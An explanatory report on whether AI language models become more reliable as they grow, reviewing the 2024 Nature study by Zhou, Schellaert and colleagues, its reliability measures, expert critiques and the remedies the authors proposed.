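# Extrapolating reliability trends of AI models to larger scales

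## What are reliability and scale in an AI model?

Reliability in an AI model is how far people can depend on its successes and predict its failures. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of tasks the model gets right. Some researchers have found models growing more accurate without becoming correspondingly dependable, and Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues concluded in a 2024 study in *Nature* that general-purpose AI needs a fundamental shift in design. It is unclear whether results from a handful of model families can support so broad a conclusion, or whether the trends behind it will hold in models much larger than those the researchers tested.

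### How developers build and scale a model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The model contains a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths of those connections, called weights, make up nearly all of the model's parameters. A training algorithm sets the parameters by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with real text and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error.

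Training has two main stages. The first, pre-training, uses most of the data and produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the usual methods as further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on people's preferences or on automatic checks, such as whether code works. Developers also use post-training to make "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

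Scaling up a model means increasing its parameters, its training data or the computation used to train it, and usually all three. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mid-sized base model with 30.5 billion parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026), about 90 times as many. Training computation has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all.

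Even the parameter count is ambiguous. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which a routing component activates only a few blocks of the network for each token. The Qwen model uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of 671 billion, as Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. DeepSeek V3 is therefore twenty-two times the size of the Qwen model by total parameters but eleven times by active parameters, so a chart of reliability against "model size" will look different depending on which count is used.

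Mixture of experts is a feature of a model's architecture, which is the structure of its network. Most leading models share the same broad architecture, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism weighs which parts of the input are relevant to each prediction. Raschka compares models from GPT-2 in 2019 onward and finds their structures strikingly similar, though many details have been refined. This similarity makes it hard to test claims that architecture causes unreliability, because researchers have few leading models with a really different architecture to compare. Architecture does not include the training data, the training method, the scoring rules of a test, or the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a plan). A model with such scaffolding is called an agent.

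A model family is a series of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training. Examples include GPT, LLaMA, BLOOM and Qwen3, whose models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Families are convenient to study because size varies while much else stays the same. But models in a family may also share defects, so ten models from one family are weaker evidence about AI in general than ten models from ten developers.

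### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose a company tests two AI customer-service agents, and each handles 80% of requests correctly. The steady agent always fails on refunds, which make up a fifth of requests, and always succeeds on everything else. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on any request, whatever its kind. The company can use the steady agent by having staff handle refunds and leaving the other requests unchecked. With the erratic agent, staff must either check every request or accept that about one customer in five will get a bad result, without knowing which ones.

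Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw much the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that two equally accurate models that sometimes err can differ a great deal in how safely people can use them. This is their answer to the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a good enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept that objection only for a model that never errs, which is trivially consistent.

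Repeatable failures help people when they can predict them, so it matters that the steady agent's failures are identifiable. If those failures were just as fixed but followed no pattern that anyone could describe, the company could trust the agent only on requests it had already tried.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It counts a model as reliable on a category of task only if the model is always or nearly always right when the questions are clear. By that standard, the steady agent is reliable on everything but refunds, and the erratic agent is reliable on nothing. Applying this definition requires tests with very few flawed questions. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 300 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed.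 A model's last few apparent errors on such a test may therefore come from flawed questions.

### What researchers measure

The simplest refinement of accuracy is to sort responses into three outcomes instead of two: correct, avoidant and incorrect. Avoidant responses give no answer, and range from outright refusals to off-topic text. In an invented example, an older model gets 60 questions in 100 right, avoids 30 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor gets 70 right, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the share of wrong answers among those the user receives also rises, from one in seven to more than one in four. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If avoidance does neither good nor harm, the successor is better only if a wrong answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

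Consistency means getting the same outcome when a task is repeated. Runs differ partly because the software picks tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Operators can turn that randomness off in many models, but some variation remains, for instance because a busy server groups its calculations differently, which changes the rounding errors. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run agrees and 0 when half succeed and half fail. With many runs per task, the steady agent's average score across tasks is 1 and the erratic agent's is 0.36. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. In practice, the score also changes with accuracy. If the erratic agent improved to 95% on every task, its score would rise to 0.81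 even though its failures would be just as random.

Two other measures concern the confidence a model states in its answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers compute it by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence, which would be about half the time if confidence were random.

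A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its successes from its failures, and vice versa. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the errors. If it instead reports 99% on every success and 98% on every failure, a user who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake, even though the model is poorly calibrated.

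Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. The most common such change in this report is rewording, such as replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9. The ratio measures only net losses, so it would stay at 1 if rewording made a model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten others it had failed.

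### One success in k tries, or k in k

Inconsistency matters more when people need every try to succeed than when they need only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. For example, a model with a 90% chance of success per try has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 59% chance of succeeding all five times.

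Researchers call the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k tries pass@k, and the probability that it succeeds in all k tries pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test every candidate solution automatically, since only one has to work. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work where every customer needs the right result. The two can differ widely in real systems. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three tries on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, and all three times on 31%.

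People often forget that the formulas assume independent runs with the same success rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which would pass three trials in a row about 42% of the time, but it also notes that each task has its own success rate. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that repeated runs are often not independent. Putting an overall average into pᵏ can therefore give a badly wrong result, as the example of the two customer-service agents shows.

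| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in 5 tries | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all 5 tries | 80% | 33% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.36 |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out what a test needs to separate such cases. If a test runs each of M tasks N times, the variance of the average score (the square of its typical error) is (τ² + w/N)/M. Here τ² is how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and w is how much outcomes vary between runs of the same task. For the steady agent, τ² is 0.16 and w is zero; for the erratic agent, τ² is zero and w is 0.16. With one run per task (N = 1), the two agents have the same expected score and margin of error, so the overall result can't be used to tell them apart. Many benchmarks report only a single score from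 a single run.

More runs shrink w/N but don't change τ², so only more tasks can reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks. The same applies to model families. Asking three families a million more questions will show precisely how those three behave, but will provide very little information about a fourth.

### Three kinds of trend

A trend is a regular change in one quantity as another changes, such as a falling error rate as models grow. An extrapolation extends the trend beyond the measured range. It always requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, and that choice can determine the result. For example, *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their agent study, notes that a straight line through their data would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They reject the straight line and expect going from 90% to 99% to be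 about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, in which case reliability would approach 100% but never reach it.

People also confuse trends along different axes. A trend across model sizes compares larger and smaller members of a family, ideally with the same data and training. This comes closest to isolating the effect of scale, but the models usually differ in more than size. Qwen3, for example, includes a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters for every token and a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about a tenth of them. Developers also sometimes train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which makes the small model a partial copy rather than an independent data point.

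A trend across stages of training compares a base model with its own post-trained versions. Size and architecture stay fixed, so any difference comes from post-training. If errors become more frequent, a different post-training method might be enough to reduce them, and there is little reason to attribute the increase to the model's size.

A trend across release dates reflects every change between models, including changes in size. Moonshot's K3 is larger than its predecessor K2, but it also has a new attention mechanism, a sparser arrangement of experts, and revised training and data. Kimi reports a single figure for the combined effect of the structural and training changes, a gain of about 2.5-fold in scaling efficiency. If K3 proved more reliable than K2, that alone would not show that its size was the reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January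 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. The rate of improvement can also change. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Forecasting from release dates therefore partly means predicting what new methods developers will find.

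## What did the 2024 study of three model families find?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models become more reliable as developers enlarge them and train them to follow instructions. They compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The later models answered more questions correctly, but they also gave more wrong answers because they left far fewer questions unanswered. They still failed at some tasks that people consider easy. The study included two early versions of GPT-4 but no reasoning models, so its results describe an earlier generation of AI.

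Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and allow for. In their example, early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Those models were reliable at addition in this sense, even though they were useless for it. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people reason to trust them with short sums, but they sometimes failed at a request such as "Add 3913 and 92", even though the same model might succeed if the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

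### The models and the questions

The study tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Seventeen were base models, which the researchers call "raw", and fifteen were post-trained, or "shaped up". Post-training varied widely between families. BigScience trained its BLOOMz models further on many tasks written as instructions, without human feedback. Meta used human preferences and safety training for its LLaMA-2 chat models. OpenAI also used human feedback, and it filtered the outputs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

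Each model answered questions from five task sets. For each set, the researchers chose a measurable feature that tracks how hard people expect a question to be, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They converted this feature to a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of people who would fail the question.

| Task set | Questions | Basis of the difficulty rating | Example, with its rating |
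|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carrying operations | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | Unscramble "efe" (18) |
| City geography | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Science | 1,544 | People's judgements of difficulty | Multiple-choice question on light passing through a diamond (37) |
| Text transformations | 730 | Length of input and output, and the edits between them | Extract the domain from an email address (39) |

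The ratings affect what counts as "easy". People expect about a third of the population to get the five-digit sum wrong. The Toronto question rates 92 even though Toronto is a famous city, and the paper's other two geography examples rate 93 and almost 100. A model that fails the easiest geography questions therefore fails at something most people couldn't do either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ratings run high on some sets for this reason. The evidence about easy tasks comes mainly from the other four sets.

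To test the effect of wording, the researchers asked every model each question in 15 ways, using phrasings they took or adapted from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million answers, too many to mark by hand, so they wrote pattern-matching rules to sort the answers into correct, avoidant and incorrect. They turned off random token sampling, so the study measures how outcomes vary between wordings but not how they vary between repeated runs of the same prompt.

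GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write up to 1,000 tokens on most of the sets, while the other models were limited to 72 for an anagram and 256 for a sum. The researchers chose limits that would fit the answer in about 99% of cases. But a higher limit also lets a model write out some working before it answers, which may have given GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a small advantage unrelated to their size.

### Six indicators of reliability

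The researchers computed three indicators, each in two versions. One separates correct responses from all others. The other separates incorrect responses from correct and avoidant ones, which it groups together as "prudent".

The simplest indicator is the proportion of responses that are correct, or prudent.

Prompting stability measures how likely an outcome is to stay the same when the wording changes. For the correctness version, the researchers take cases in which the model was right and compute the chance that it is right again under a randomly chosen wording. They also compute the chance that a model that was not right is again not right, average the two probabilities, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. The steady customer-service agent described earlier, which fails only on refunds, would score 100. The erratic agent, with its 80% success rate, would score about 0, because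 the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, which rescales to 0. If it improved to 95%, the average of 0.95 and 0.05 would still be 0.5. Unlike the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, prompting stability therefore does not rise just because accuracy does. In the notation used earlier, it equals τ²/(τ² + w), where w is now the variation between wordings. This is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between questions.

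Difficulty concordance measures how closely a model's results match a sharp step, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure on everything beyond it. A model with perfect concordance would be easy to use, since people would only have to learn where the step was. But concordance can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, and its successor gets 92% and 60%. The successor has lower concordance because its success rate drops less sharply as questions get harder. Lower concordance makes difficulty a poorer guide to where a model will fail, even if the model doesn't fail more often at any level of difficulty.

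### More right answers and more wrong ones

The post-trained models did better than the base models on three of the six indicators: the proportion of correct answers and both versions of prompting stability. They did worse on the proportion of prudent answers and on the concordance of correct answers with difficulty. The concordance of prudent answers changed little. The claim in the paper's title that models "become less reliable" therefore depends on giving more weight to the indicators that got worse. The wording in the abstract is more tentative ("may have become less reliable"). An earlier working title, which appears in slides for the tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP*, was also more tentative and began with a question, "Scaled-up, Shaped-up, but Letting Down?"

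Accuracy rose in all three families as models became larger and developers post-trained them. Models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, and this relationship was strong in every case except BLOOM on addition. However, the researchers found no level of difficulty below which models stopped making mistakes. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, once scores on the science set were adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions.

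The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect from the easiest up to medium difficulty. The researchers were looking for this kind of safe range, and it appeared in one of the two most capable models they tested. This shows that a transformer trained in the usual way could have such a range on at least one broad set of questions, though a single case doesn't establish a trend. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release on the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, contrasts the findings with a 2022 prediction by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the mismatch with human expectations might shrink over time. The other four task sets give little support to that prediction, but the science results fit it.

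Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, questioned whether the tasks were representative. He told Science Media Centre Spain, in *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly difficult for language models, and that few people use the models for them. This makes results on those tasks weaker evidence about everyday use. The objection applies less to the text transformations, which include reformatting data, rescheduling an agenda and listing a patient's medicines. Both GPT and LLaMA models also made errors on easy examples of these tasks.

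The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that *Nature* had received the manuscript in June 2023, more than a year before publication. He tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that failures still occurred in o1-preview and three other newer models. For example, o1-preview unscrambled the letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These failures are compatible with the improvement Haya Coll saw, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the problem and did not measure how often it occurs.

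### Avoidance gave way to wrong answers

The clearest change was in the GPT family, where wrong answers replaced much of the models' avoidance of questions. Avoidance fell sharply between GPT-3 ada, the smallest base model, and text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from 2022. It rose a little in GPT-3.5 and then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA family changed in the same direction, but less.

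Much of the older models' avoidance was a failure to engage with the question rather than caution. Zhou and colleagues found that base models often produced text that could not be interpreted as an answer. Post-trained models more often stated that they did not know, which the researchers regard as progress, but they did so inconsistently and too seldom to offset the general fall in avoidance. Some of the avoidance that disappeared was therefore failure to engage, and its loss matters only because it had made it obvious that the model was no help. A plausible wrong answer gives no such sign, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same problem in current products.

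The models also did not avoid hard questions much more than easy ones. The researchers found a link between avoidance and difficulty in only a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science, and it was weak. In other cases, avoidance sometimes rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept increasing. As a result, there was no range of questions in which a model always succeeded or always declined, so users could not rule out a wrong answer in any range.

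Rewording the prompt mattered less in the later models. The base GPT models and all the LLaMA models were highly sensitive to it, even on addition, where the request is clear. Some base models could answer easy questions only when the prompt was worded in certain ways. The post-trained GPT models were much steadier and the LLaMA chat models somewhat steadier, though both were still sensitive in some cases. Some wordings also worked better on hard questions but worse on easy ones, so a user who chose a prompt because it solved a hard problem might get more errors on easy problems.

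### Could people catch the mistakes?

Zhou and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited online, mostly non-experts. In one, participants said how difficult they expected questions to be and also answered them. The researchers used these results to choose and calibrate the difficulty ratings. In the other, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure".

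The most dangerous mistake in this second study was to accept a wrong answer as right. Participants typically did this for 10% to 40% of wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. The rate was low enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Those tasks are simple to check. For example, someone who can't solve an anagram can still compare its letters with those of the proposed word. People recognised when questions were hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them, even though they could say they were unsure.

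This is good evidence that asking ordinary users to check the output is a weak safeguard. It is weaker evidence about professional use, because a chemist would catch more errors in chemistry than an online volunteer, and someone about to act on an answer has more reason to check it than someone filling in a survey. But people often consult a model because they don't know the answer, and in that respect the volunteers resemble real users.

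### What scale did and what post-training did

The comparison of older with newer GPT models mixes changes in size with changes in training. To separate them, Zhou and colleagues plotted the share of each kind of response against the computation used in training, with separate trends for base and post-trained models. They could include only the 26 of 32 models whose training computation was known, which were all the LLaMA and BLOOM models and the four GPT-3 base models. This excluded the six post-trained GPT models, including both versions of GPT-4, so the trend ends at LLaMA-2-70b and omits the model in which avoidance almost vanished.

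The best evidence on post-training comes from comparing nine base models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA-2, with post-trained versions of the same size and pre-training. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Scale cannot explain this difference, since post-training the largest BLOOM model added only about 2% to its training computation. The researchers stored the weights of the largest post-trained BLOOM model (BLOOMz) at reduced precision to fit it on their hardware, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat. But this is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the same pattern appeared across the pairs.

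Avoidance also fell between GPT-3 davinci and text-davinci-003, which both have 175 billion parameters, so a larger network did not cause the drop. But the researchers' table gives no training data or computation for text-davinci-003, so this comparison is less well controlled than the nine pairs.

The effect of scale is less certain. Larger models were correct more often, whether or not they were post-trained. But wrong answers did not become less common with scale, and among base models they became considerably more common. Avoidance therefore fell, since every response was classed as correct, wrong or avoidant. A plausible explanation is that small base models often don't treat a question as something to answer, while larger ones more often continue it with an answer, right or wrong. If so, errors among base models rose partly because larger models had learned the question-and-answer format,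 and this effect would stop once models attempted nearly every question.

The selection of models also limits what the trend can show. Training computation ranged from 6.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 1,300. But every model below 4 × 10²² was a GPT-3 or BLOOM model, and all the LLaMA models were above that level. A line fitted to the pooled data could therefore reflect differences between families as well as the effect of scale. The post-trained models provide even weaker evidence. Only the three LLaMA-2 chat models had human-feedback training, and their computation differed by less than a factor of ten. The other six were BLOOMz models, which were trained very differently from a modern chatbot.

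The study provides fairly strong evidence that the post-training of that period led models to give wrong answers where they would previously have avoided answering, and weaker evidence that scaling alone did so. The researchers suggest that both effects may come from developers' goals, such as high benchmark scores and helpful-looking answers, rather than from scaling or post-training as such.

### Which measure deserves the name?

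In their scaling analysis, Zhou and colleagues also computed wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. They call a high share "ultracrepidarian", meaning giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. The share rose markedly with scale. This measure can give a very different impression from others, as an invented example shows.

| Per 100 questions (invented) | Model A | Model B |
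|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Avoidant | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong, as a share of all non-correct responses | 25% | 87.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 50% | 37% |

B is much worse than A by the ultracrepidarian measure, but the same responses show that B is more likely to be right when it gives an answer. The share of non-correct responses that are wrong can rise even when wrong answers become no more common. If a model's wrong answers stay at 35 in 100 while its correct ones rise from 40 to 60, the share rises from 58% to 87.5% because there are fewer non-correct responses.

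Suppose a user believes every answer a model gives but can choose whether to use the model. A right answer gains the user 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an avoided question scores 0. A then yields 20 − 20L points per 100 questions, so it is worth using only if L is below 1. B yields 60 − 35L and is worth using if L is below about 1.7. B is the better choice whenever either model is worth using. The share of wrong answers among those given is the useful measure for this user, and the newer kind of model is an improvement despite its extra errors.

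For people who have no choice, however, such as patients whose clinic has installed a model to answer their questions, the total harm matters. Once the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 2.7 times the benefit of a right one, A does less harm than B, though the clinic would do better to use neither.

The case for preferring A is much stronger if its mistakes are easier to spot than B's. Suppose people accept every right answer, but only 10% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, the two ends of the range from the checking study. They then accept 20 right answers and 2 wrong ones from A, and 60 right and 14 wrong from B, so errors make up 9% of the answers they accept from A and 19% from B. A is now the better choice whenever a wrong answer does between 3.3 and 10 times as much harm as a right one does good. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether newer models' errors are that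 much harder to spot. The study's main text doesn't show this, because it breaks down people's checking mistakes by the difficulty of the question and not by model.

The ultracrepidarian measure is most useful to developers, who want to know how often a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. A user cannot apply it to an answer without already knowing that the answer is not correct. For a user deciding whether to believe the model, the share of given answers that are wrong is closer to the ordinary meaning of reliability, especially if reported separately for easy and hard questions. An organisation responsible for every outcome also needs the total number of wrong answers that people fail to catch.

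Later researchers have reached opposite conclusions about scale, partly because they measure different things. Vendrow and colleagues counted models' errors on tests after removing flawed questions, and found that more capable models tended to be more reliable. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how quickly models' output deteriorates over a single response, and concluded that bigger models are less reliable.

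## What change did the study's authors call for?

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues call for a "fundamental shift" in how developers design and build general-purpose AI, particularly for high-stakes uses, in which people need to know where errors are likely. The proposals later in the paper are more modest than that phrase suggests. They concern what developers reward in training, what data they collect and what safeguards they put around the model, and a developer could try all of them without changing the network's architecture.

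### The proposals in the paper

In their most technical proposal, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could use the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, to encourage difficulty concordance and to discourage wrong answers that people would accept as right. Such a loss might penalize a model more for failing an easy sum than a hard one, and more for a convincing mistake than an obvious one.

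The paper doesn't specify a formula for the loss. Concordance can fall when a model improves on hard questions, so a developer who rewarded concordance alone might get a model that is worse at them. A model that declined every question would never mislead anyone, but it would be useless. Any such loss would therefore have to reward accuracy as well. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues want developers to find the right level of avoidance rather than the highest or lowest.

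Training of this kind would need much more data on which questions people expect to be hard and which wrong answers they fail to catch. The researchers call for a collective effort to gather it. They suggest that developers could use the data to train AI supervisors, which would take over much of post-training. For medicine and other critical areas, they propose specialised language models that can decline to answer or that work alongside a separate AI supervisor.

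José Hernández-Orallo, the study's senior author, told *Nature* about a simpler remedy. "You can put a threshold," he said, as quoted by Futurism, so that the chatbot says it doesn't know when a question is challenging. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he also wanted developers to fix errors on easy questions so that people could learn where to use a model and where not to.

A threshold would not be enough without that second step. A model that gets 92% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right would give 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones on 50 of each. If a threshold made it decline all the hard questions, it would give 46 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That prevents 20 wrong answers but loses 30 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The four errors on easy questions would also remain, and those are the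 questions where users are least likely to watch for mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues warn that readers "may rush to conclude" that all scaling and post-training is unsuitable for making models reliable. They think the problems may instead come from what developers were aiming for, and they wonder "whether this could all be different". Larger training sets tend to include more difficult material, which can outweigh simple examples in the loss, and post-training has usually penalised answers that hedge.

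The press release from Universitat Politècnica de València omits this warning and all of the specific proposals. It quotes Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, as saying that models are becoming "increasingly unreliable from a human point of view" and that "a fundamental change is needed". Someone who read only the release could easily conclude that the researchers had found a flaw in the technology itself.

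### Four levels of change

A "fundamental shift" could happen at any of four levels. The table shows what each might involve if a model sometimes got short sums wrong.

| What changes | Example | Does the 2024 paper propose a change at this level? |
|---|---|---|
| What training and tests reward | Penalise a wrong sum more than an admission that the model can't do it | Yes, through the loss function and better human data |
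| The system around the model | Send sums to a calculator, or have a second program check them | Yes, through options to decline and AI supervisors |
| The network architecture | Build a component for exact arithmetic into the network | No |
| Reliance on one general-purpose model | Have a hospital calculate doses with a program made only for that | In part, through specialised models for medicine |

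Changing the rewards includes changing how people mark tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right will score better on average by guessing than by declining to answer.

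A developer can add an option to decline at either of the first two levels, by training the model to use it or by writing separate software that blocks the question. Five of the study's six authors had already explored the second approach in a 2022 workshop paper, *Reject Before You Run*, about small "assessor" models that predict how a large one will perform (Zhou, 2024, *Curriculum Vitae*). Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside expert who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, suggested the still simpler change of showing users notices about the quality of an answer. He pointed out that companies could add these without modifying the model, as some already did for questions about elections.

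Evelina Leivada's team made a deeper criticism after giving models short comprehension questions, as described in UABDivulga (2025), a science magazine of the Autonomous University of Barcelona. In one question, John reads to himself, to Anthony and to Franck, and the models had to say whether anyone had read to Franck. Some replied that it was impossible to say for certain. Leivada concluded that good performance may hide defects inherent in language modelling as a method, and that reasoning cannot emerge as a by-product of statistical inference. This is mainly an objection to learning from text prediction, so it would also apply to a network with a different architecture if developers trained it in the same way.

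The word "fundamental" is still defensible if it refers to developers' aims. Companies alter architectures fairly often, as Moonshot did when it gave K3 a new attention mechanism. They may be less willing to accept lower scores on popular tests in return for models that decline to answer more often, especially if competitors don't do the same. On this reading, the study supports a large change in the industry's priorities. It offers much less support for replacing the transformer, because the researchers compared no other architecture and their explanation of the errors doesn't depend on a particular architecture.

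### Objections from outside experts

Three of the four academics who commented for Science Media Centre Spain noted that the study left out newer models. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the work rigorous and accepted that such a study has to use a fixed set of models, because new ones appear every week. Kaltenbrunner thought the most important omission was o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, and he also considered some of the tasks unusual. The fourth, Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid, said the results confirmed what he already suspected.

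Pablo Haya Coll thought it reasonable to extend the study's conclusions to GPT-4o and Llama 3, because their developers had used much the same technical approach as before. He did not extend them to o1, which relied on a new way of training models and producing answers. If that new approach reduced the errors, that would be evidence that a new architecture isn't needed, since the changes he describes are in how models are trained and used.

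Curto also said that training data may contain the answers to published tests, which would make the models look better than they are. He recommended complementing the study with LiveBench, a benchmark designed to avoid this problem. The concern applies more to the science questions, which came from existing collections, than to the sums, which the researchers generated at random.

### The later examples

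The follow-up document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues presents dozens of failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. The researchers call the examples "anecdotal". The university's press release omits that qualification and says the researchers "have further found" that the problems remain in the newer models.

The document gives two pairs of questions for each model. Both questions in a pair come from the same task set, but the model solved a very hard one and failed a much simpler one. For instance, LLaMA also failed to unscramble "myyum", which o1-preview had turned into "mummy". However, two of the eight pairs are about city geography, where most people can't answer even the easier questions.

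Other examples show models attempting questions they could not answer. The researchers drew these questions from the hardest 1% of each task set, which is about 16 questions for anagrams. The two o1 models usually spent 50 to 140 seconds on such a question before giving a wrong answer, which shows that a model could work on a problem at length and still not detect that it had failed.

The examples of sensitivity to wording are weaker. Each shows a model answering correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. But the researchers ran every model except LLaMA through its ordinary chat interface, where answers can vary even if the user repeats the same prompt. With one attempt at each wording, the difference could be due to chance. LLaMA's example is more convincing because the researchers turned off random token sampling.

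Selected examples are enough to refute the claim that reasoning models had eliminated these failures, but they can't show how common the failures were or whether they were becoming rarer. If researchers searched all 1,570 anagrams in the study for mistakes, they would find about 157 from a model that fails one in ten and about three from a model that fails one in 500. Either model would give them an example as striking as "mummy", although the second fails one-fiftieth as often.

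Haya Coll's informal test of o1-preview has the opposite weakness, because he looked at problems that GPT-4 had failed. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but on different questions, would also have looked better on those problems. Neither his test nor the researchers' document measures the change between model generations.

To measure a failure rate, researchers need to choose the questions before seeing the results and count every outcome. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports such counts for 18 recent models on simple text and image tasks. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Even these figures may not match everyday use, because the researchers favoured tasks on which a failure would be surprising.

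### The authors' later position

Four of the six authors studied the subject again with a larger team in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The paper still describes current AI systems as "highly unreliable and unpredictable", but its main result is that a separate program can predict many of their failures.

In their method, GPT-4o first rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it requires. A further rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. The team then trains an assessor on these ratings and one model's past results to estimate that model's chance of success on a new question. The assessor does not use the model's answer, so a company could use it to reject a question before running the model.

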